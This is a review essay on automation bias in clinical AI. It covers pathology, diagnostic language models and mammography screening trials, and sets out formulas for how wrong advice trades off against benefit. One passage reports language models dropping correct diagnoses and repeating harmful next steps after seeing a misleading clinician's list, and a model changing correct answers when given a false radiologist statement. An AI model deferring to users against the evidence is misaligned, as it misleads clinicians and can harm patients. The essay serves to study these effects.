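Pathologists, who examine tissue under a microscope, routinely estimate what percentage of the cells in a sample are tumour cells. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 trained pathology experts to make this estimate for 20 images. The experts worked alone first and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. They judged half of the images in each round under time pressure.

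The AI improved the experts' estimates overall, but in about 7% of cases an expert whose unaided estimate was right gave a wrong one after wrong advice. Time pressure made these reversals larger but not more frequent. More experienced experts, and those more confident in their unaided estimates, relied less on the AI.

Because the answers were percentages, the researchers could also measure how far each expert moved. The usual measure is the weight of advice:

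weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If an expert first says 40%, the AI says 60% and the expert settles on 50%, the weight given to the advice is 0.5. A weight of 0 means the advice had no effect, and 1 means the expert adopted it completely. People typically give advice a weight of about 0.3, though 0.5 would be reasonable when the adviser is as good as they are. Rosbach and colleagues instead used a regression model to estimate how much the expert's first estimate and the AI's figure each influenced the final answer. They found that the AI's figure counted nearly as much as the expert's first estimate, which they call anchoring. The AI's influence was stronger under time pressure.

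This result may overstate the AI's influence. Consider an expert who never looks at the AI's figure. Her second estimate will still resemble it, because both are attempts at the same true percentage. Suppose that the first estimate, the AI's figure and the second estimate each equal the truth plus an independent error. A regression of the second estimate on the other two then gives:

weight on AI / weight on first estimate = variance of first estimate's error / variance of AI's error

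If the expert and the AI are equally accurate, the two weights are equal even if the expert ignored the AI. Hurried first estimates contain more error, so the AI's apparent weight also rises under time pressure. A model that accounts for the true value of each image would avoid most of this problem. A third round without AI would check this directly and show how many of the 7% of reversals were ordinary inconsistency.

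### How the software's error rate sets the total harm

A much larger pathology experiment found far fewer reversals. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, tested an AI program for lung tissue with four senior and four junior pathologists. In a randomised crossover design, each pathologist diagnosed 658 cases with and without the AI, four weeks apart, which gave 5,264 pairs of readings. Accuracy was 83.2% without the AI and 91.7% with it.

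The AI's prediction was wrong in only 120 of the 5,264 pairs, which is the number that 15 difficult cases read by eight people would produce. In 12 of those 120, a pathologist who had been right without the AI changed to a wrong diagnosis. The AI still brought a net gain of about 447 correct diagnoses.

The harm from wrong advice is a product of three shares:

harm per case = e × a × s

The share of diagnoses that wrong advice overturns is the product of three rates: how often the software is wrong, how often the reader would have been right alone on those cases, and how often she then gives up the right answer. In the lung trial, the software was wrong in 2.3% of cases, and readers gave up a right answer in 12 of 120 such cases, or 10%, so wrong advice overturned 0.23% of all diagnoses. If the software had been wrong in 30% of cases, as in the main part of the 2023 mammography experiment,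 the same behaviour would have overturned 3%. The 7% that Rosbach and colleagues found is about 30 times the lung trial's 0.23% if it is a share of all estimates, but this alone doesn't show that their experts were more easily misled.

The lung trial also does not show that pathologists resist nine wrong predictions in ten. Many of the pathologists may have misdiagnosed the 15 cases that the program got wrong on their own, and those who did had no correct diagnosis to give up. If they were right unaided in half of the 120 readings, they gave up one correct diagnosis in five.

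The pathologists made more errors by rejecting the AI's correct advice than by following its wrong advice. Of their roughly 437 errors with the AI, at least 317 happened when it was right. This minimum assumes that they were wrong every time the AI was. If they had always followed it, their accuracy would have been 97.7%. Radiologists in Rezazade Mehrizi's mammography experiment would also have done better by always following their software, although it was wrong far more often than the pathologists' AI.

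AI raised the pathologists' agreement with one another from 0.55 to 0.76 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But readers who consult the same program are also more likely to make the same mistake, which makes a second reader a weaker safeguard.

Outside experiments, hospitals may not know how often a program is wrong. Sánchez describes a commercial program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hundreds of American hospitals adopted before anyone tested it independently. An independent test on 38,455 hospital stays later found that the program missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors could not notice these error rates because they saw the alerts one patient at a time.

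Wrong advice also affects the treatment of real patients, which no reader study can show. *Black Box Warning*, a review of language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of electrocardiograms that software had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the label in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs to control heart rhythm or prevent clotting. Some of those clinicians might have misread the tracing without the software.

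### Ranked lists of possible diagnoses

A differential diagnosis, or differential, is a list of the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms, usually with the most likely first. For sudden chest pain, it might include a heart attack, a clot in the lung and acid reflux. The physician then orders tests to tell them apart and re-ranks the list as results arrive. Large language models can now produce such a list from a written case history within seconds.

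A list of possible diagnoses can anchor a physician through its order or what it leaves out. A physician who sees "heart attack" at the top may look for facts that support it and stop when enough fit. If the true condition is absent, the physician may never think of it, just as someone reading a mammogram may overlook a tumour that the software has not marked. The omission is hard to notice in a long list because the list seems thorough.

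Physicians can also fail to use good advice because they hold on to their own first idea. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned 50 physicians to use either conventional reference sources or the same sources plus the language model GPT-4. Median diagnostic reasoning scores were 74% without the model and 76% with it, not a significant difference. The model alone scored 92%. The researchers suggest that physicians may have written poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but they did not test this.

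### Biased predictions and their explanations

Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when predictions are wrong for a systematic reason, in an experiment published in *JAMA*. They gave 457 hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and asked them how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were, since a patient may have more than one. Some cases came with predictions from a standard model and others from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to give a high chance of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over.

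Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The standard model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, and the biased one lowered it by 11.3. Half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps on the X-rays that were meant to explain the model's advice. The biased model's heatmaps highlighted areas that had nothing to do with the diagnosis, which should have shown the clinicians that its advice was unreliable. Even with these heatmaps, the biased model lowered accuracy by 9.1 points. The improvement of about two points over the biased model without heatmaps could easily be due to chance, with a 95% interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better.

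The study by Jabbour and colleagues is stronger evidence about heatmaps than the mammography experiments. It had hundreds of clinicians, an unaided baseline and heatmaps that revealed the fault. The Milan experiment had only six readers and a fixed order, and a radiologist made the heatmaps in Rezazade Mehrizi's experiment by hand. Most participants in the Jabbour study still failed to use the heatmaps. However, the participants were not radiologists, and a breast specialist might more easily see when a heatmap highlights the wrong part of an image.

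### Trials with erroneous language-model advice

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues at Lahore University of Management Sciences tested whether training protects physicians from errors by a language model. Their trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), included 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group received unaltered recommendations, while the other received recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the six cases.

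Three colleagues scored the physicians without knowing which group each physician was in. The average score was 84.9% with sound recommendations and 73.3% with flawed ones, an adjusted difference of 14.0 points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with sound recommendations and 76.1% with flawed ones. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician.

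If the scores cover all six cases, and the two groups did equally well on the three with sound advice, they differed by about 28 points on the other three. As in the 2023 mammography experiment, nobody worked without advice, so this figure may overstate the harm. Sánchez also points out that the trial had no untrained group. The 20 hours of training did not prevent the effect, but the effect might have been larger without the training.

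The team then tried to reduce the harm. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), 72 trained physicians judged six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three. Half of them also saw the model's overall accuracy on a standard test, and a score and traffic-light colour for each recommendation. Each recommendation's score was the average of ratings by three language models from different families. Physicians who saw these signals scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

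The traffic light marked which recommendations to doubt, whereas Kunar's participants learned only how good the software was in general. This difference may explain the apparent conflict with Kunar's finding that accuracy figures made people worse at a simulated mammography task. Selective prediction also identifies doubtful advice, but it withholds that advice, while the traffic light leaves it visible to the physician. The trial can't show which of the two signals helped. Other models may also detect planted errors more easily than genuine ones, since models that learn from similar texts could make the same mistakes.

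*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that showing physicians a model's reasoning did not help them when its answer was misleading. Physicians diagnosed patients with rare blood diseases, tried again after seeing the model's answer, and tried a third time after seeing its reasoning. After a misleading answer, their second diagnoses usually stayed the same or got worse. The published odds ratio for this effect is 46, with a 95% interval from 6 to more than 5,800. It also counts unchanged answers together with worse ones, though a physician who keeps her own answer after bad advice has done nothing wrong.

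The trial in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* looked for over-reliance in real consultations by comparing the notes of physicians who had received a chatbot's assessment with the notes of those who had not. A classifier could barely distinguish them, which the researchers call compelling evidence that physicians were not copying the chatbot. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but if the chatbot was wrong for one patient in 50 and the physician followed it, the notes as a group would look much the same.

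### Advice before or after the physician's own list

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested with 70 clinicians whether the AI or the clinician should give an opinion first. In both arrangements, the AI then summarized where the two agreed and disagreed and commented on each point. According to a listing of the trial, accuracy was 85% with the AI first, 82% with the clinician first and 75% with conventional resources.

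These are averages over all the advice, and the AI was presumably right in most cases. An arrangement that makes clinicians more receptive will therefore tend to look better, even if it also makes them easier to mislead. This makes the three-point difference between the two orders weak evidence about how well either one protects clinicians from wrong advice.

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, 2022) found that participants in a radiology task who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. They also found its advice less useful, and when they disagreed with it they were less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. Kunar's students also became more likely to dismiss correct prompts after deciding first. Recording an answer seems to make people attached to it without making them better at judging the advice.

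Another approach is to make physicians reconsider an answer they have already given. *If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023) reported ophthalmologists' opinions of three designs. "Hear the story first" hides the AI's assessment until the doctor has examined the patient's data and entered a diagnosis. "Decision justification" has the doctor give reasons, and "consider the opposite" shows an opposing answer after the doctor has entered their own. "Consider the opposite" might counter the attachment that Fogliato observed, but the study did not measure errors, and its title suggests that doctors may not have time for these steps.

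Physicians who list their own diagnoses first face a further problem if they show the model that list. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, gave 61 published case histories to 21 versions of eight language models. Each model produced a differential alone, then another after seeing a clinician's list and being told to carry out its own analysis. The percentage of differentials that shared at least three diagnoses with an expert's list rose from 65.8% to 93.5%.

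When the clinician's list left out the correct diagnosis, the models were on average 5.4 percentage points less likely to include it. GPT-4o fell by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro hardly changed. The models also repeated harmful next steps from the misleading clinician, though newer ones generally did so less than GPT-4o. The researchers told three of the models that the clinician was unsure, and this recovered some of the lost accuracy.

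A physician who shows a model her differential diagnosis before it produces its own is anchoring the model. If it then returns a similar list, she may take the agreement for independent confirmation and become more confident in a mistake. Roy and colleagues found a related effect in a small pilot with radiology images, where the newest of four models changed 10 of its 13 correct answers when it was given a false statement attributed to a radiologist. A physician who wants an independent second opinion should write down her own differential and withhold it until the model has produced one.

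Current mammography software doesn't have this weakness, because it analyses the images without receiving the radiologist's opinion. A future assistant that discusses a case with the radiologist could have it.

### What carries over to mammography

Wrong advice also lowered accuracy in nearly every other clinical setting, including in the experiments by Bernstein and Jabbour, which compared it with no advice. Less experienced people were again easier to sway in the aneurysm, radiography and pathology studies. Settings differed in how well specialists resisted wrong advice, and the reasons affect how far the other studies can predict what happens in breast screening.

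Wrong advice misled even the physicians who had the most time per case. Screening readers spend about half a minute on a mammogram, the radiologists in the aneurysm experiment spent two to four minutes on a scan, and Qazi's physicians had more than 12 minutes for each patient. Time pressure may make reversals larger, as Rosbach and colleagues found, but giving readers more time would probably not remove the problem.

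Sánchez proposes that the effort of checking advice matters more. A radiologist can check a mark on an image by looking at the marked spot, but a physician checking a suggested diagnosis has to repeat most of the reasoning behind it. He presents this as an untested hypothesis, but it is consistent with the findings that the neuroradiologists rejected false alarms and the trained physicians accepted false diagnoses. It may also explain why missing prompts are so troublesome in mammography, since the reader has no marked spot to look at and has to search the whole breast again.

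A written case history contains facts that can contradict a suggestion, such as a normal blood test or a fever that began too early. Screening readers have little more than the images and perhaps some earlier ones. Readers with a case history should therefore be safer from wrong advice. This was true of the advanced residents who judged written breast reports, but not of Qazi's physicians, whose errors could involve any disease. The facts in a history help only if the reader knows what they imply for the diagnosis in question.

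Expertise therefore has to be judged relative to the task. An experienced emergency physician may be close to a beginner at reading chest X-rays, and a breast radiologist may be too, when looking for the faint cancers that both software and readers miss. The neuroradiologists knew which harmless structures look like an aneurysm, so their resistance to wrong advice is a poor guide to how screening readers will behave on the hardest mammograms.

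Studies also differ in how they decide which answers are correct. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, had 51 school students judge 50 knee X-rays for arthritis, with and without AI. When scored against the labels in a public database, the students' accuracy rose from 60.4% without AI to 65.3% with it. A panel of one radiologist and two residents then called 23 of the images indeterminate, and on the other 27 the gain was smaller and no longer significant. Whether a student counted as having wrongly followed the AI therefore depended on who had supplied the answers. In mammography, biopsy provides a firmer standard for cancers, but experiments that score BI-RADS categories against expert opinion have the same weakness.

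Most of these studies tested advice that pointed to a spot on a scan or named a disease, in patients who were often ill. In screening, nearly all the women are healthy and the software usually reports finding nothing. Among the imaging experiments here, Bernstein's is the closest parallel because it planted four cases in which the software missed a cancer. Radiologists missed about a third of those cancers with the software, after missing almost none of them when reading alone.

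## Results from screening practice

In reader studies, radiologists see wrong advice far more often than real software gives it, and no patient depends on their decisions. Data from ordinary screening avoid both problems, but nobody knows at the time which advice is wrong. A cancer that both the software and the radiologist miss is found only later, when the woman notices a lump or returns for her next screen. Most studies of screening practice therefore measure the overall effect of introducing software, without separating out the effect of wrong advice.

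### CAD in American clinics

The US Food and Drug Administration approved CAD for mammography in 1998. Few clinics used it until 2002, when Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, began to pay more for it. By 2008 radiologists were using it for 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015, *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*).

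An early assessment, published in 2007, covered 429,345 mammograms from 43 facilities in Washington State, New Hampshire and Colorado between 1998 and 2002. Seven of the facilities introduced CAD in that period, and all seven chose the ImageChecker, the product used in the UK trial. The table shows their results before and after they introduced CAD.

| Measure at the seven facilities | Before CAD | With CAD |
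|---|---|---|
| Women recalled | 10.1% | 13.2% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| Biopsies per 1,000 mammograms | 14.7 | 17.6 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 |
| Invasive cancers found per 1,000 | 2.98 | 2.63 |
| Ductal carcinomas in situ found per 1,000 | 1.17 | 1.57 |

The increases in recalls and biopsies were statistically significant, but the changes in sensitivity and in the number of cancers found were not. Ductal carcinoma in situ is a growth still confined to a milk duct, and it may never become dangerous. It often appears as calcifications, which early CAD marked readily, so one would expect a shift towards these growths if radiologists were responding to the prompts.

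Applied to these figures, the signal-detection model from the 2004 British experiment suggests that radiologists became more willing to recall women without getting better or worse at telling cancers from healthy breasts. The z-scores for sensitivity and specificity add up to 2.15 before CAD and 2.13 with it. A comparison across all 43 facilities, adjusted for differences between patients, radiologists and clinics, was less favourable to CAD, with an area under the curve of 0.92 without it and 0.87 with it.

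Radiologists using CAD recalled fewer healthy women in the Seattle experiment but more in these clinics. Readers of an enriched test set already recall many healthy women (28% of them in Seattle), so false prompts can add fewer recalls. Unfamiliarity with the software doesn't seem to explain the increase in the clinics, since it was no smaller when the researchers left out each facility's first three months with CAD.

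Only 156 of the women screened with CAD had cancer, too few to measure a change in sensitivity. The researchers estimated that a reliable answer would take about 750,000 mammograms, half of them read with CAD. A later analysis of 1.6 million mammograms from 90 centres, 25 of which used CAD, found a much smaller effect. NEJM Clinician reports that specificity fell from 91.9% to 91.4% at the centres that introduced CAD, and that sensitivity did not change.

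### The same radiologists with and without CAD

Lehman and colleagues examined 625,625 digital mammograms that 271 radiologists had read between 2003 and 2009, about four-fifths of them with CAD. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without it, and specificity was 91.6% and 91.4%. Neither difference was significant. The results were the same when the researchers excluded each radiologist's first year with CAD.

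The more worrying result comes from 107 radiologists who read mammograms both at sites with CAD and at sites without it. Their sensitivity was 83.3% with CAD and 89.6% without it. After adjustment, the odds that they would recall a woman with cancer were 0.53 times as high with CAD (95% interval 0.29 to 0.97). Their specificity hardly differed, at 90.7% with CAD and 89.6% without it. According to the signal-detection model, if they had raised their specificity this much just by being more reluctant to recall women, their sensitivity would have fallen by only about one point, rather than six.

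This comparison removes permanent differences in skill between radiologists, which the comparison between facilities could not do completely. But it depends on few missed cancers, so a few more would have changed the result considerably. The 107 radiologists read 45,990 mammograms without CAD. If cancer was as common in these as in all the mammograms read without CAD, they would include about 226 cancers, of which the radiologists would have missed about 24.

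The women screened with and without CAD also differed. In the whole data set, 73% of the mammograms read with CAD came from women who had had one about a year earlier, compared with 58% of those read without it. Frequent screening leaves smaller cancers to find. In the 43-facility study, radiologists detected 77% of cancers when the previous mammogram was 9 to 15 months old and 88% when it was 21 to 27 months old. Lehman and colleagues adjusted for the time since the previous mammogram, age and ethnicity, but their comparison of the 107 radiologists did not adjust for breast density, which was missing for 40% of all the mammograms read without CAD. They also acknowledge that radiologists may have used CAD more often on difficult cases, and advise caution because the comparison was a subgroup analysis.

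Missing prompts may well have contributed to the 6.3-point loss of sensitivity, but differences between the sites or the women, or chance, probably account for part of it. If CAD failed to mark 20% of the cancers and made no difference to the rest, radiologists would have had to lose about 31 points of sensitivity on the unmarked ones (6.3 / 0.20), more than four times the loss in the Seattle experiment. If CAD missed 40% of the cancers, they would still have had to lose about 16 points.

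Neither study can show that automation bias caused its result. To do that, researchers would need to know whether CAD had marked each missed cancer and what the radiologist would have decided without it. The 43-facility study recorded CAD use only by facility and month, and Lehman and colleagues had no record of where the prompts fell. Radiologists in the 43-facility study recalled too many healthy women, which suggests that they gave in to false prompts, while those in Lehman and colleagues' study missed more cancers, which suggests that they trusted CAD when it failed to mark a cancer. Automation bias could explain both errors, but it could also explain almost any change in a radiologist's results after CAD arrives, so it is hard to test with totals.

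Random assignment would have dealt with the differences between women and sites. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) reports a trial that randomly assigned 31,057 women at three English centres, but it compared one reader using CAD with two readers working without it. The two arrangements detected almost the same share of cancers. Since no woman had a single reader without CAD, the trial can show that CAD and a second reader were about equally useful, but not how often a missing prompt misled a reader.

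### Interval cancers in MASAI

Newer evidence comes mainly from Europe. MASAI, the Swedish trial cited in the first section as an example of double reading, is the largest randomised trial of AI support to report on interval cancers. Interval cancers are the best available evidence of what screening missed, because they include cases in women whom both the software and the radiologists had judged healthy.

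Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with AI support or to ordinary double reading, and analysed results for 105,915. In the AI group, only examinations with the software's top risk score of 10 had a second reader. Radiologists could see the score for every examination. For scores of 8 to 10, they could also see marks on suspicious areas, each with its own score from 1 to 98. AJMC's *AI-Supported Mammography Caught More Cancers During Screening* (2026) reports that 16 radiologists read the mammograms and that all but two had more than five years' experience.

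The table combines the detection figures from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (2025) with the follow-up from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

| Measure | AI support | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
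| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers had decided beforehand that AI support would be acceptable if they could rule out an increase in interval cancers of more than 20%. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the trial narrowly met this standard. It did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, since a difference this size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.41). In *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, Allegretto nevertheless reports a 12% reduction as a finding.

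The increase in sensitivity was significant, but there was no matching drop in interval cancers. The groups were almost equal in size, and the AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. If all the additional cancers would otherwise have caused symptoms before the next screen, interval cancers should have fallen by about 76. Most of them would probably have been found at the next screen or later, and some perhaps never. Finding a cancer one round earlier can still help the woman, but it is a different benefit from finding one that was about to cause symptoms.

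The trial's result is reassuring for the screening programme as a whole, because the benefits made up for any harm from the software's errors, with 44% less reading work. But comparing the trial's two groups doesn't show how often wrong advice caused a missed cancer. A woman whose cancer received a low score had one reader instead of two, and that reader could see the low score and no marks. If the reader missed the cancer, the cause could be the effect of the low score on the reader, the lack of a second reader, or a tumour that nobody would have seen.

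The American radiologists interviewed for *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI* (Hall, 2026) welcomed the result but doubted how far it applies in the United States, where one radiologist normally reads each mammogram and AI would therefore be added to a single reader instead of replacing a second one. One of them, Amy Patel, also asked whether less experienced readers would do as well. Nearly all the readers in MASAI were experienced, so its results can't settle this. Two of her colleagues noted that the trial covered only one round of screening and that radiologists' reliance on the software might grow or shrink as they get used to it.

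### A choice of software in Germany

PRAIM, an observational study at 12 German screening sites, is larger than MASAI but has a weaker design. Between July 2021 and February 2023, 119 radiologists screened 463,094 women, 260,739 of them with AI support. With AI, they found more cancers (6.7 against 5.7 per 1,000 women) and recalled slightly fewer women (37.4 against 38.3 per 1,000).

The radiologists chose whether to use the AI, so the women were not randomly assigned to the two groups. If radiologists used it more often for certain kinds of examination, the researchers would have to correct for that, and any such correction is uncertain.

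The software gave advice in two ways. It labelled some examinations as normal. For others, it prompted the radiologist to look again only if the radiologist had judged the examination unsuspicious and the software had rated it highly suspicious. This second function resembles the selective advice that Baltzer recommended, because the radiologist decides before the warning appears. The "normal" label gives reassurance before the radiologist has decided, and it would be wrong whenever the software had missed a cancer. A higher detection rate for the two functions together doesn't show whether the label by itself led radiologists to miss cancers.

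### Ignoring the software when it is right

ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study of almost 55,000 women, found signs of the opposite mistake, radiologists giving too little weight to AI. Two radiologists and Lunit's software each assessed every mammogram. If any of them flagged it, a panel of radiologists discussed it and decided whether to recall the woman. The panel recalled 1,348 of the 5,480 women it discussed.

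AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* groups the results by who flagged the mammogram. The last column of figures is the product of the first two.

| Flagged by | Recalled by the panel | Had cancer, of those recalled | Cancers found per 1,000 women flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 4.6% | 22% | 10 |
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% | 5 |
| Both radiologists, not AI | 57.2% | 2.5% | 14 |
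| AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% | 97 |
| AI and both radiologists | 82.6% | 34.2% | 282 |

When one radiologist had flagged a woman, the panel was three times as likely to recall her as when only the AI had. Yet among the women recalled, cancer was more than six times as common in those flagged only by the AI as in those flagged by one radiologist. Karin Dembrower of the Karolinska Institute and her colleagues conclude that radiologists rely more on a colleague's opinion than on the software, and that this may hide part of the software's benefit.

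The figures don't show how many cancers the panel missed among the 95.4% of AI-flagged women it did not recall. Cancer would naturally be common among the other 4.6%, because the panel recalled only the most suspicious cases. If the panel had recalled AI-flagged women as often as those flagged by one radiologist, it would have found about three more cancers per 1,000 women flagged if 3.4% of the additional women recalled had cancer, and about 21 more if 22% did. Interval cancers will help to narrow this range.

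Dembrower and colleagues also accept that the panel may not have distrusted the AI. Mammograms that only the AI flags may contain signs that are hard for radiologists to see, and even if the AI is right, a panel can't easily justify recalling a woman for something that none of its members can find.

The third row of the table covers mammograms that both radiologists had flagged and the AI had not. The panel recalled more than half of these women, although only one in 40 of those recalled had cancer. These radiologists did not rely on the AI's negative result often enough to avoid many false recalls. By contrast, the British readers in the experiment by Taib and colleagues relied on negative results from Lunit's software when it had missed cancers.

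The difference in procedure may explain this better than a difference in trust. In the British experiment, each reader saw the software's marks while deciding alone. In ScreenTrustCAD, the software was an additional reader, and two radiologists had already committed to an opinion before the panel met. An independent AI reader can still mislead the panel, but a wrong negative result from it does not keep a case that a radiologist flagged from being discussed.

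According to AuntMinnie's 2023 report on the main result, one radiologist working with the AI performed about as well as two radiologists and produced fewer false positives. The combination also found 4% more cancers. The researchers were still concerned that radiologists accepted too many of the software's wrong flags and too few of its correct ones.

### How harm and benefit can coexist

Radiologists can miss cancers because of wrong advice in a programme that finds more cancers overall. Suppose that the software flags a share s of all cancers. On those it raises readers' sensitivity by g points, and on the rest it lowers their sensitivity by h points. The net change in sensitivity is:

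net change = s × g − (1 − s) × h

Setting this to zero gives the share of cancers that the software must flag to break even:

s = h / (g + h)

In the Seattle experiment, CAD raised sensitivity by 0.4 percentage points on marked lesions and lowered it by 7.3 on unmarked ones. CAD would therefore have to mark about 95% of cancers (7.3 / 7.7) for the gain to offset the loss. Overall sensitivity would fall by 1.1 points if CAD marked 80% of cancers, and by 0.4 points if it marked 90%.

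This figure is demanding mainly because the gain is tiny. Radiologists already found 83% of the marked lesions by themselves, and the prompts hardly helped with the other 17%. The table shows how the break-even share changes with a larger gain, for two sizes of harm. The second size is the fall of 32 points in the British experiment with commercial AI.

| Gain on flagged cancers (g) | Break-even share if h = 7.3 | Break-even share if h = 32 |
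|---|---|---|
| 0.4 points | 95% | 99% |
| 2 points | 78% | 94% |
| 5 points | 59% | 86% |
| 10 points | 42% | 76% |

If correct flags raised readers' detection rate by 5 percentage points, software that flags 90% of cancers would produce a net benefit even if the rate fell by 32 points for the cancers it did not flag. In a programme that screens 100,000 women, of whom 700 have cancer, readers would find about 31 additional cancers because of correct flags and miss about 22 that they would have found alone. The programme would report nine more cancers detected, but its figures would not show the 22 missed cancers, except perhaps as interval cancers with no recorded link to the software.

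The three quantities are not independent, so the table is only a guide. Software that finds fainter cancers raises s, and probably g too, because readers need help with these cancers. The cancers it still misses are likely to be very faint, and readers who would have found only 20% of them without the software can lose at most 20 percentage points. But readers may trust a more accurate program more and follow it more often when it is wrong. The formula also leaves out false alarms, which need a similar calculation for healthy women.

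In July 2026 the journal *Radiology* published the British experiment and, a week later, the study in which AI brought general radiologists closer to the detection rate of breast specialists. Filippo Pesapane, writing in AuntMinnieEurope, treats the two results as pointing in opposite directions and argues that the difference depends on who is reading with the software. By the same arithmetic, the choice of cases would be enough to explain the difference. The alarming British figure covers only cancers the software missed, while a detection rate covers all cancers, most of which good software flags.

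General radiologists may also have more to gain. If a generalist alone finds 70% of the cancers that the software flags and a specialist finds 85% (both figures are invented), the software can add at most 30 points for the generalist and 15 for the specialist. A generalist can therefore benefit more on average even if wrong advice harms both equally, or harms the generalist somewhat more. A hospital with no breast specialist might reasonably accept this trade-off, but it would still need to know h for its own radiologists, which it can't learn from an improved detection rate.

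### What programmes would have to record

Screening programmes already record recalls, biopsies and cancers. To measure harm from wrong advice, they would also have to record what the software displayed for each woman, including the positions and scores of any marks, the threshold and the software version. Without these records, nobody can tell afterwards whether the software had flagged a missed cancer. Readers would also have to mark where they saw something suspicious, so that a recall for a harmless spot does not count as a detected cancer.

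The programme also needs to record the reader's decision before the advice appears. If the system stores both this decision and the final one, the programme can count how often readers withdraw a correct recall. This count would miss cancers that readers overlook in the first decision because they expect help and search less carefully.

Pesapane advises radiologists to write one line each time they overrule the AI or it overrules them. He argues that after a year the list would show where the software fails in that department. The list would take little effort to keep and would be a useful record of commission errors and dismissed findings. But a reader who never notices a tumour has no disagreement to write down, and neither does one who glances at an image without marks and agrees with the software. The list would therefore miss most of the errors that were most troublesome in the experiments.

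Programmes would also need to follow up interval cancers and have radiologists review the earlier images. If a cancer was visible on those images and the software left it unmarked, the software may have caused harm, but this is uncertain because radiologists reading without software also miss visible cancers.

A comparison group without advice is therefore most important. Kristina Lång of Lund University, who leads the MASAI team, told Allegretto that they are running the same software on the control group's mammograms, which radiologists had read without it. The team can then compare the two groups of readers separately on low-scoring and high-scoring examinations. This comes close to the unaided control that Skitka used with her students. The researchers are also reviewing the interval cancers to see which were visible.

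A moderate effect will still be hard to detect in MASAI. Including interval cancers, the AI group had about 420 cancers and the control group about 355. If the software gave low scores to a tenth of them, the comparison would include about 40 cancers in each group, enough to detect a difference of roughly 30 percentage points but not one of seven. Low-scoring examinations were read by one radiologist in the AI group and two in the control group, so a difference could reflect the missing second reader.

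A programme could solve the second problem by showing the software's output to some single readers and hiding it from others at random. The necessary size follows from the standard formula for comparing two proportions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 40% to 30% on cancers that the software misses, each group needs this many of them:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.70) / 0.10² ≈ 353

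If 7 women in 1,000 have cancer and the software misses a tenth of those cancers, each group would need about 500,000 women to include 353 missed cancers, or about a million women in total. That is far more than in any trial so far, but less than half the number the English programme screened in 2024/25. The programme's double reading would also limit the risk to women in either group if the second reader worked without the software's advice.

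### What the profession and the law ask

Five radiological societies from North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand warn in a joint statement, *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024), that automation bias may be stronger when a radiologist is tired or when there are too few radiologists to supervise the software. Programmes are most likely to want AI under those same conditions. Lång presents the reduction in reading work as particularly relevant because breast radiologists are scarce.

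The societies ask hospitals to teach radiologists the principles and limits of AI, to test a product on their own patients before introducing it, and to monitor its accuracy afterwards. Brady and colleagues also want attention paid to display design, since radiologists who face more and more complicated screens will find the tools less useful. Diagnostic Imaging likewise uses the British experiment to argue for routine local audits. An audit of the software alone would measure s in the calculation above, the share of cancers the software flags. Measuring g and h requires an audit of the readers as well.

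The European Union's AI Act normally treats software for reading mammograms as high-risk, because that category covers AI that is, or is a safety component of, a medical device that needs an independent assessment before sale. Article 14 requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it. They must also be able to remain aware of the possible tendency to rely too much on the output, which the article calls automation bias, particularly when a system makes recommendations for a human decision.

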